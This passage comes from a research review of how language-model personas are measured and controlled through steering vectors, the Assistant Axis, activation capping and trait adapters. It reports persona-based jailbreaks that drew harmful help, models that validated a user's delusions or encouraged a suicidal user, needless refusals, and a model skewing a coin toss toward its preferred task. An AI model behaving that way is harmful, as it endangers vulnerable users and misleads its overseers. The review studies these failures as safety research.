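| Primary-school teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent work (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The general row for gpt-oss-20b omits "evil" because the model refused to write examples of it. Exaggeration had the largest gain in both models, at 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness and hallucination were also among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy was among the top five in gpt-oss-20b.

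Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training, and that steering mostly brings out departures from them. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated seven of the clinician traits as desirable, including all six natural ones, such as empathy and trustworthiness. This supports the conclusion about defaults, but it rests on one person's judgement.

The part about steering is less certain, because a trait with a baseline of 95 can't gain more than five points. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative strengths, which could show whether steering can weaken a default. In the Qwen model that Feng and colleagues used, a strength of −1 lowered dependability from 93.5 to 68.9 and calmness from 96.1 to 54.8. Defaults may therefore be hard to strengthen but fairly easy to weaken.

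Zeng and colleagues could reproduce 49 of the 53 labels for Qwen3-8B from its unsteered answers alone, so the labels largely reflect which traits the model already shows rather than how it responds to steering. Averaging over layers can also hide a usable direction. If steering added 45 points at one of five layers and nothing at the others, the average gain would be 9 and the trait could count as intractable.

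The result for agent work does not show that the model would persist through a long task. In one question, a teammate has stopped because its instructions were ambiguous, and the model must say how it would proceed. A resourceful reply shows only that the model can describe a resourceful approach. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they had gpt-oss-20b grade its own answers and did not compare their vectors with random ones.

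### When two traits combine

Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen3-8B along two directions at once for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. They applied each vector at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score in the pair with its best score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed at 50 or above and neither fell by more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20 points.

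| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 40 |

In all 40 collapses, both traits were steerable. The collapsed pairs include evil with sarcastic and angry with evil, which are not opposites, so opposed meanings do not explain the collapses. Destructive pairs had a higher average cosine similarity (0.24) than constructive pairs (0.13) or dominant pairs (−0.02).

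Some of these collapses may have happened because the combined push was too strong. Each vector was already at the highest strength in the study. Adding two vectors of equal length produces a push 41% longer than either alone if they are at right angles, and 57% longer if their cosine is 0.24. Repeating the pairs at lower strengths would show whether the traits themselves conflict.

These results test a stronger claim by Feng and colleagues, who argue that personality vectors are approximately at right angles, so users can add, subtract and scale them with predictable results. In their main test of independence, they held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1.

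That pair is one of ten possible pairs of Big Five traits, and several of the vectors are far from independent. The calm and dependable vectors have a cosine of 0.75, which is an angle of 41 degrees, and the outgoing and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.64. Feng and colleagues argue that the side effects are small and predictable. Steering towards nervousness at strength 2 raised nervousness by 84 points and carelessness by 15. When they added the inventive and nervous vectors at strength 1, carelessness rose by the sum of the two separate effects.

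Only 64 of the 171 pairs in the larger study combined well, though nearly all should have if the traits were independent. Feng and colleagues' results may differ because of the pairs and steering strengths they chose. Compassion had an unsteered score of 91, so it would count as natural by the larger study's thresholds, and no pair with a natural trait collapsed in that study. Inventiveness and nervousness would both count as steerable, but Feng and colleagues combined them at strength 1 instead of 2.5. Vector addition may therefore work at moderate strengths and fail at high ones. The studies also used different Qwen models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

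### A near-tie with fine-tuning

*PERSONA* reports its main result on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. GPT-4o rated how strongly answers from Llama 3 8B showed each end of a trait, from 1 to 5, and the researchers added the two ratings to get a score out of 10. Steering averaged 9.60, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning with a small adapter, 9.43 for a prompt with a fuller trait description, and 8.39 for a prompt with one adjective.

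Steering clearly beat the one-adjective prompt, mostly on openness and neuroticism. It beat the fuller prompt by only 0.17 points, and that lead depended on which model wrote the contrasting instructions used to extract the vectors. Steering scored 9.60 with instructions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 9.28 with instructions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was below the fuller prompt's score.

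The near-tie with fine-tuning is also less informative than it seems, because both scores are close to the maximum. The benchmark rewards a strong display of the trait, so a caricature could score as well as a believable character. It doesn't measure whether users can set a trait to a moderate level, which steering might do better than a prompt.

Feng and colleagues also let a model adjust its own personality during a conversation. Before each reply, the model predicted a strength for each Big Five trait, and the system steered it to match. In one scenario, a public defender had to decline a lunch invitation to meet a court deadline, so the system raised dependability and lowered compassion and sociability. Over 800 turns, steered replies beat unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. But the steered models also had an extra step to think about the situation. The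 researchers could have isolated the benefit of steering by adding the same predictions to the prompt in words instead.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the text says, whereas the effect of a persona prompt depends on what the model has learned about people who fit the description. *Persona Non Grata* compared activations under the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B, at layers important for safety. Persona prompts with and without example dialogues produced similar activations (cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92). Steering toward the same persona produced activations much less similar to those from prompting (0.11 to 0.20).

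Prompting a model to adopt a trait can have a large effect on its test scores. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted models with strings of adjectives such as "extremely lazy" before giving them standard benchmarks. Prompts for low conscientiousness lowered the safety test scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick by 20 to 40 percentage points, and substantially lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Prompts for high extraversion lowered all three models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points but had little effect on MMLU.

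These prompts probably did not remove any knowledge. A model playing a negligent person may give the answers that such a person would give. A prompt that combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism reduced accuracy on everyday moral questions by 26 points in GPT-4.1 and 22 in Llama 3 70B, but reduced MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Role-playing does not easily explain why low conscientiousness alone reduced MMLU accuracy much more. Fitz and colleagues used a single prompt format and warn that small changes in wording can change results greatly, so the difference may not come from the traits.

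There is less evidence on how steering affects ability. Feng and colleagues found that their self-adjusting system barely changed MMLU scores, but it had set the steering strength near zero for those questions. The test therefore shows that the system can avoid steering a model much when personality is irrelevant, but it provides little evidence of how a strongly steered model would perform.

Steering and prompting can give opposite results on safety. *Persona Non Grata* used each method to give models one of 25 personas, then counted how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 62% of the time on average under steering and 17% under prompting. In Gemma 3 27B and two Qwen 3.5 models, prompting led to more unsafe answers than steering. The ranking of personas from safest to most dangerous under prompting was similar across models, with correlations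 of 0.71 to 0.96, but it did not predict the ranking under steering.

In Llama, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when described in a prompt but the most dangerous when the researchers steered the model towards it. The difference remained after they matched how strongly the persona showed on harmless prompts, so a stronger persona under steering does not explain it. They found that Llama's conscientiousness direction points partly away from a direction linked to refusing requests. A diligent character completes the tasks it receives, so the conscientiousness direction may also encode some general willingness to comply. This explanation fit combinations of traits less well in one of the Qwen models.

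The reversal does not occur in every model. In Qwen 2.5-7B, Feng and colleagues found that steering towards dependability barely changed the rate of unsafe answers, while steering towards carelessness raised it by 3.8 percentage points from 25.3%. Developers who plan to steer a model therefore need to test it at the layers and strengths they will use, even if the same persona looked safe in a prompt.

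## The space of characters and the Assistant Axis

The trait directions discussed so far each represent one quality, such as altruism or carelessness. A persona combines many qualities, so researchers have also looked for the directions along which whole characters differ. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues mapped hundreds of characters inside three open models and located the default Assistant among them. The main direction on their map seems to measure how closely a character resembles the Assistant.

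### A map of 275 roles

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, ranging from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. They then built a map for each model in five steps:

1. They prepared five system prompts for each role and a shared list of 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
2. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
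3. An LLM judge picked out responses that were *fully role-playing*, with no mention of being an AI. It also picked out *somewhat role-playing* responses, in which the model still called itself an AI but showed some features of the role. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of a role's responses, keeping the two kinds of response apart. A role could therefore have two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463.
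5. They subtracted the average of all the vectors and ran a principal component analysis on what remained.

Lu and colleagues call the result persona space. Four components explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are few components, given that each activation has thousands of values, although averaging 1,200 responses per role had already removed most of the variation within each role. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects content and syntax.

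To compare the maps, the researchers checked whether the same roles lay at the same ends of each component in different models:

| Component | Correlation between Qwen and Llama | Correlation of Gemma with the other two | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 | Role-playing to Assistant-like |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 | Collective to individual in Qwen and Llama, informal to systematic in Gemma |
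| Third | 0.56 | Near zero | Unclear, and different in each model |

Only the first component is clearly common to all three models. It has evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits and found a similar leading component, with calm and methodical at one end and flippant and mercurial at the other.

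### How the axis differs from the first component

To find the Assistant's position, Lu and colleagues had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none. They then placed the average of these default responses on a scale for each component, from 0 for the lowest role to 1 for the highest. Of the first ten components, the Assistant was extreme only on the first, where the average was 0.03 from one end of the scale. On each of the other nine, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

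The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

v = d − (1/n) Σ rᵢ

Here d is the average activation for the default responses, rᵢ is the vector for the i-th fully role-played character, and n is the number of such characters. The first component comes from the roles alone, whereas the axis uses the default responses directly. At the middle layer, the two have a cosine similarity above 0.71, so the angle between them is less than 45 degrees.

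An axis of this kind exists in any model, because any two averages differ by some vector. It is more informative that the first component points in roughly the same direction, even though it was computed without default responses. The method may partly explain this agreement. The analysis included the somewhat role-playing vectors, so a contrast between remaining an AI and dropping that identity was partly built into the data. The first component also does not always have this meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default responses did not fall at one end of it, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis from the difference of means.

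### What another list of roles would show

The choice of roles can change which direction is the first component. Suppose characters differ in two unrelated ways, with a variance of 9 for resemblance to the Assistant and 4 for social scale (whether they speak for one person or a whole institution). Resemblance to the Assistant is then the first component, with 9/13, or 69%, of the variance. If some ghosts and bards were replaced with central bankers and worried parents, the variances might become 4 and 9, which would make social scale the first component without any change to the model.

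Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) came close to running this experiment in *The Granularity Axis*. They used the same 240 questions with 75 roles at five levels of social scale, from individuals to nations and global bodies. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues mapped, the first component explained 46% of the variance and was almost identical to the direction from small-scale to large-scale roles (cosine 0.98). The default Assistant was near the middle level. In two smaller models, the scale direction had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis.

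Qin and colleagues also checked whether their component only reflected differences in what a parent and a banker say. They had two models process the same text under each role prompt, and the activations still ordered the roles by scale, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. The same control would be useful for the Assistant Axis, since ghosts and consultants write very differently.

Lu and colleagues accept that their list of characters is probably incomplete, but take the small number of components as a sign that they captured the important ones. That argument is weak, because a narrow list would also produce few components. Researchers could choose characters more systematically, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did by clustering personas by their measured preferences and taking one from each cluster.

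The axis itself depends less on the exact roles. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen3-32B from a random subset of 30 roles and 50 questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. So there is good evidence that a stable direction separates the default Assistant from this population of characters. Whether it is the main way a model's characters differ depends on which characters are included.

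### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues first tested whether the axis affects how readily a model drops its identity as an AI. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Unsteered models often replied that they were language models. Steering them away from the Assistant made them take on the roles more fully. As an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma seldom claimed to be human and tended to use software-like or mystical names. Under strong steering, Gemma and Llama shifted to a theatrical, poetic style whatever the role. This style might be what an average of many fictional characters sounds like, or it might be a sign that the activations had left their usual range.

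The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play someone who would willingly help with a harmful request. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the requests came without a persona. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses. In most cases the models still engaged with the subject but offered something harmless. For example, Llama suggested boycotting a polluting company instead of vandalising its property.

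### Drift in long conversations

A model can also move along the axis when nobody steers it or assigns it a role. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. They had three other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. Activations stayed in the Assistant's range during coding help and mostly stayed there during writing help, but they moved well away from it when the simulated users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own nature.

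The researchers then looked at what kinds of message came before the lowest scores. In some, users demanded that the model reflect on its own processes or describe what its experience was like. In others, they disclosed emotional vulnerability or asked for writing in a particular personal voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end.

A model's position on the Assistant Axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Conversations may therefore drift largely because users' messages do, and the data only partly support the idea that the model gradually loses its character. Some of the movement could also reflect subject matter,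 since a reply about grief will resemble a poet's writing more than a reply about code will. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending the same message at the first turn and the fifteenth.

Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts whether a model will respond harmfully. In another experiment, the first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and the second contained a harmful request. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variance. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, but further away the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied with more harmful requests. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default character, with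 little indication of the values of the character it has adopted.

In one of the longer simulated conversations, a user had grandiose beliefs about AI consciousness and their family was worried. Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama did not treat a user's suicidal statements as an emergency and responded with encouragement. In both cases, the model's activations had moved away from the Assistant end of the axis before the harmful reply.

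### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant could damage useful behaviour, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that intervenes only when an activation falls too low on the axis. If its projection onto the axis is below a threshold, activation capping raises it to the threshold. Otherwise the activation stays as it is. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the threshold. Despite the name, τ acts as a floor.

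Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the floor τ = 5. An activation at (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is above the floor, so it does not change. An activation at (3, −1) has a projection of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which is 4 below the floor. The rule adds 4v, or (2.4, 3.2), and moves the activation to (5.4, 2.2), whose projection is 5. Ordinary steering would move both activations by the same amount.

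To set τ, the researchers collected the projections of 912,000 responses, including default and role-played ones. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and found that the 25th, which was close to the average for default responses, gave the best balance between safety and ability. They seem to have counted percentiles from the Assistant end, since they describe the 1st as stricter than the 25th. If so, the floor would raise about three quarters of these projections, including those of many default responses, which would rise slightly.

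Capping had to cover more than one layer to be effective. The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of each network. These settings reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the work gives a figure of roughly 50%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and a few rose slightly.

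This is a good result for such a simple intervention, but much of the harm remains. The jailbreaks had worked at least 65% of the time, so after a 60% reduction they would still work at least 26% of the time. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of test they report results on, so the balance probably looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

Capping also improved the simulated conversations about delusions and suicide. But the researchers replayed the users' original messages, and a real user might have reacted differently to the new replies.

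### The Assistant in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues reported translating the prompts and extracting the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

Random error explains little of the difference between the English and Swahili directions. Two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969, and two Swahili ones had a cosine of 0.886. If both languages shared one true direction, random error of that size should reduce the cosine between their extracted directions only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

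Languages that are more common on the web had axes closer to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.774. Chinese was the main exception, with a cosine of only 0.62. The default and role-played responses were also further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include some rule-following related to how the model handles politically sensitive subjects, but they did not test this.

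These differences create a problem for activation capping. When the researchers projected each language's default responses onto the English axis, only the English responses were above the English threshold. Capping with that threshold would alter the model's normal behaviour in all 30 other languages, especially the least common ones. The researchers measured only these projections, so the effect of capping on the answers is unknown.

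Default responses were less distinct from role-played ones in less common languages, which suggests that the Assistant may be weaker in those languages. This is better evidence than a low position on the English axis, because activations differ between languages for many reasons. But the smaller distinction could also result from poorer role-playing, since Qwen fully adopted its roles in 82% of responses in common languages but only 38% in the least common. GPT-5.6 Sol did the translations, and no native speakers checked them.

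The English axis still works fairly well for steering in other languages. In nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along the language's own axis made the model give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. A developer could therefore probably reuse the English direction in other languages more safely than the threshold.

### The persona selection model

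*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on earlier work, including that of Andreas. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many human, fictional and AI characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

On this account, a training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so training a model on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in unrelated conversations too. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is not a sign of malice, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear. This contrast is good evidence for the account, because the model learns to write much the same code in both cases.

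Marks and colleagues also cite the Assistant Axis, which they describe as already existing before post-training. Part of the evidence comes from comparing the base (pre-trained only) and instruct (post-trained) versions of Gemma 2 27B. The first three components of persona space had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions, and the vectors for each role had similarities above 0.99.

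However, Lu and colleagues recorded the base model's activations while it read responses written by the instruct model, not while it wrote its own. The similar components show that the base model already distinguishes between these characters in much the same way when it reads them, but they do not show that it would produce the same characters or that it has a default persona of its own. The figure of 0.99 is also hard to interpret without the cosines between different roles, which may also be high because all of a model's activations share a large common part.

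Steering provides more direct evidence because the base models wrote the text themselves. The researchers took the axis from instruct models and added it to base versions of Gemma and Llama as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. The direction therefore already had a related meaning in the base models, although its link with being an AI seems to have come later.

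*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions extracted early in pre-training can still steer the finished chatbot. This supports the claim that post-training reuses existing traits, but it doesn't show that the Assistant's particular combination of traits existed before post-training.

Post-training also helps form a model's character, rather than only revealing one that is already finished. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model a persona with chosen values from the start of pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. A base model's answers may therefore reveal little about the values its chatbot will show.

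Marks and colleagues discuss evidence that complicates their own account. Post-trained models have some internal features that their base models lack, including ones related to refusal. Such features may also be harder for researchers to recognise, in which case the known examples would exaggerate how much post-trained models reuse features from their base models. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin toss that would decide its next task. Across many versions, it gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave the two results nearly equal probabilities. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was meant to be the user's.

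They are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything a chatbot does. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. Users would get the same false denial either way, but in the second case no character is lying, so a probe for dishonesty might detect nothing.

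## Trained adapters and learned codes for personality

Steering and activation capping change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Developers can instead train a small change to the weights, called an adapter, and store it separately from the model. If one adapter raises extraversion and another lowers neuroticism, a user could in principle adjust the strength of each. Researchers have also assigned each of thousands of people a list of numbers that makes a model write more like that person, without deciding in advance what any of the numbers mean.

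### How an adapter changes the weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x by large tables of weights. An adapter adds a second table, ΔW, to one of these tables, W, so that the layer computes

(W + cΔW)x = Wx + cΔWx

The scale c is 0 for the original model and 1 for the adapter as trained. Setting c to 2 doubles the change, and setting it to −1 reverses it.

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which builds the weight change ΔW by multiplying a tall, thin matrix B by a short, wide matrix A. For example, if B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), their product BA has the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Every row is a multiple of the first, so the change has rank 1. A rank-64 adapter for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the 16.8 million in the table.

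Given the input (1, 1, 1), A produces 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and B turns this into 4 × (1, 2, 0) = (4, 8, 0). Given the input (0, 1, 0), A produces 0 and the adapter adds nothing. Steering would add the same vector in both cases. An adapter can therefore learn to express a trait in some contexts and have no effect in others.

To combine two adapters, users add their ΔW tables. (Adding the A's and B's separately would also create the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody trained.) Within one layer, the two effects add exactly. But later layers don't respond in proportion to changes in their input, so the effects on behaviour may not add. *Personality Vector* (2025) had already proposed merging weights to control the type and intensity of a model's traits, but how well this works has to be tested.

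### Training ten adapters for the Big Five

Luke Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained two adapters for each Big Five trait, an amplifier to raise it and a suppressor to lower it. They adapted a recipe from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, which has three stages:

1. *Constitution.* The researchers describe the character in first-person statements. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten for each character, covering habits such as gentle teasing. Baines and colleagues used a simpler template: the model is like someone high on the trait, is unlike someone low on it, and does not vary on the other four.
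2. *Preference training.* A larger teacher model reads the constitution and writes a preferred response to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation then trains the student model to make that response more probable relative to a rejected one.
3. *Introspection.* The student writes about its own character and talks to a copy of itself, then trains on the transcripts. Maiya and colleagues used 10,000 self-descriptions and 2,000 conversations of ten turns.

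In the original recipe, the rejected response comes from the student with no character instructions, so the two responses differ in the trait and in every other way the teacher's writing differs from the student's. A trait direction that partly measures answer length has the same problem. Baines and colleagues had the teacher write both responses, and found that this gave cleaner directions and made it easier for amplifiers and suppressors to move a trait in opposite ways.

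They trained the ten adapters and a control on Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated the work with fewer tests on five Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. A multiple-choice test measured how the models described themselves, and LLM judges scored the traits in the models' writing.

### How far each dial controls one trait

Each of the ten adapters moved its target trait in the intended direction, and by more than it moved the other four. The effect mostly rose steadily with the scale, and an amplifier applied at a negative scale suppressed its trait. The trait changes stayed strong when the researchers reduced the adapters from rank 64 to rank 1. The adapters also worked on a blend of weights only a quarter of the way from the base model to the finished chatbot, so they do not seem to depend on a fully formed Assistant.

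The traits did not move independently, however. An unpublished project tried to replicate the result on Qwen3.5-4B with adapters trained from the same ten constitutions, using only the preference stage. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), the project's results page, reports each change as a share of the room left on the judge's scale. Eight of the ten adapters changed their target trait more than any other trait. The extraversion amplifier raised extraversion by 64% of the available room, but it also raised agreeableness by 39% and lowered conscientiousness by 35%. Each figure comes from only 24 responses.

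Baines and colleagues describe combinations as approximately additive. When they applied both a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier to Llama, each of those two traits ended up close to where its own adapter alone would have put it. The changes in the other three traits were harder to predict. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), the unpublished project's draft report, gives less support for additivity. Across ten mixtures of five trait directions, the typical result missed the additive prediction by 53% of its size. The project used a smaller model and built its directions by averaging adapters for single adjectives, so this result does not refute Baines and colleagues' claim, but it suggests that additivity depends on the model and on how researchers make the adapters or trait directions.

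Large scales also damage the model. When Llama had one adapter for each of the five traits, its scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, mostly held steady until the five scales added up to about 2. Beyond that, scores were much more likely to fall, by amounts that were hard to predict. Staying within that total with all five adapters limits the average scale to about 0.4. Scores fell much less in larger models.

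### Effects on frustration and refusals

Baines and colleagues also tested whether the adapters change behaviour that matters for safety. Gemma 3 27B's responses become increasingly desperate when users keep giving it unsolvable problems. Over eight turns, the neuroticism amplifier increased the frustration in its responses and the suppressor reduced it. Reversing the amplifier had an effect similar to the suppressor's, which is good evidence that the two adapters act on a shared dimension. The outcome measure was an LLM judge's rating of frustration in the text, so a calmer Gemma might be no better at recognising that a problem is impossible.

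Making Llama less agreeable made it more willing to help with harmful requests. This was hard to predict because the constitution described an agreeable character as trusting and compliant but also as altruistic. Raising agreeableness made jailbreaks less successful, but Llama also refused more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness alone only slightly changed the rates of jailbreak success and needless refusal. Combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers, at scales the researchers adjusted, reduced harmful compliance with little increase in needless refusals.

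*Persona Non Grata* found nearly the opposite when steering the same model. A conscientious and agreeable persona was safe in a prompt but dangerous under steering. This suggests that the adapters behave more like prompts than like steering vectors, perhaps because the teacher's responses show how such a character would handle particular requests. The two studies used different prompts and definitions of the traits, so a direct comparison would be worthwhile.

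The effects of adapters may also last longer than those of prompts. In 15-turn conversations, a system prompt that lowered Llama's openness gradually lost its effect, while an adapter and activation capping both kept openness steadily low. The researchers ran only 20 conversations per condition and did not match the strengths of the three methods.

### The control adapter was not neutral

To separate the effect of a trait from the effect of training, Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with the same recipe, using a constitution that instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits. When users wrongly objected to Llama's answers, the control changed the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Comparing the amplifier with the untrained model would therefore attribute to agreeableness a change that came mostly from the training recipe.

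The control's constitution could explain the result, because a model that tries not to vary on five traits may become bland or accommodating. The introspection stage could also explain it. In the unpublished draft, introspection moved all 134 of the project's adapters partly in one common direction, and steering along that direction turned ordinary advice into first-person speech in character. If the Llama adapters share such a direction, the control has it too.

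Baines and colleagues looked for a shared bias in the weights. They wrote each adapter as one long vector and ran a principal component analysis on the ten trait adapters and the unmodified model. The tenth and smallest component cleanly separated the unmodified model from every adapter, and they asked whether it might be the bias. But ten unrelated adapters would give the same result. If ten vectors have equal length and are all at right angles, they all have the same value on the smallest component, and the unmodified model has a different value. That component has one eleventh the variance of each of the others. When the researchers tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this component, the adapters lost their traits.

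Weights are also hard to compare between training runs. *20Feb-n-plus*, a persona-shattering-lasr page on adapters that raise neuroticism in Llama, reports four versions trained from different random starting points. Their weight changes had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. As with steering vectors, researchers cannot identify the one change that corresponds to a trait, so they need to judge an adapter by its effect on the model's behaviour.

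### From a discovered factor to an adapter

The ten adapters use dimensions from human psychology. Baines and colleagues also tried to extract dimensions from a model's conversations and then build an adapter for one of them. This is the sequence from discovery to control raised in the opening section.

They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with Llama 3.1 8B. Each simulated user had one of 25 personalities, and the conversations followed 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the researchers put 72 questions to the model, each of which forced a choice between two answers. They added each question to the conversation separately, which gave 180,000 answers in all. Factor analysis of these answers, with factors that could correlate, produced four dimensions, which they call TIDE:

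- *Tone*
- *Initiative*
- *Didacticism*, a tendency to teach or lecture
- *Epistemic Caution*

Cronbach's alpha was between 0.72 and 0.87, so answers to the questions for each factor were fairly consistent. If each factor had 18 questions, these values would imply an average correlation of about 0.13 to 0.27 between answers to questions for the same factor.

Every respondent was Llama, so the factors describe how one model's manner changes between conversations. Much of that change probably comes from the users and scenarios, and a different set of users might produce different factors. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, studied differences among models. Nobody has shown that models which rank high on their planful factor also rank high on Initiative, though the two may sound alike.

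The TIDE factors partly reappeared in other models, and also when Qwen 2.5-7B answered the questionnaire about the same conversations. The second result suggests that the factors don't depend entirely on how Llama describes itself, although both models could share assumptions about which manners go together. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports stronger replication across 73 to 89 versions of each of three base models, altered by prompts, examples or training. Three behavioural factors appeared in all three sets of versions, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.92, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.58 for random data. Those factors describe which traits change together when a model is deliberately altered, so they needn't match factors from ordinary conversations.

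Baines and colleagues used the constitution method to train two adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor, for Initiative, the TIDE factor that explained the most variance. The amplifier raised Initiative scores. The suppressor was weaker and less targeted, and both adapters lowered Epistemic Caution.

This result links an extracted dimension to a training method that changes a model's scores on it. It is also some evidence that the factor is named correctly, because training on a description of initiative moved the scores as expected. But the scores come from the questionnaire that defined the factor, and the method trains a model to describe itself as having the trait. Llama could have learned to say that it takes the lead without doing so more often. Researchers could check by counting how often it starts useful work that nobody requested.

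Both adapters lower Epistemic Caution, so their effects aren't simply opposite. Half the sum of their effects is the shared effect, and half the difference is the effect of the contrast between high and low initiative. If the amplifier lowered caution by 0.4 and the suppressor by 0.2, the shared effect would be −0.3, and the contrast would contribute only −0.1 for the amplifier and +0.1 for the suppressor. The training recipe is a likely source of the shared effect, given how the control adapter behaved, and running that adapter on the TIDE questionnaire would test this. For now, the adapters give moderately good control over one of the four factors, in one direction.

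### A learned code for each person

Training a model towards a factor's name can lose whatever the name leaves out. Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, instead represented each person by a code of 128 numbers learned from that person's writing, without naming any factors. They used the code to condition a model whose weights stayed fixed.

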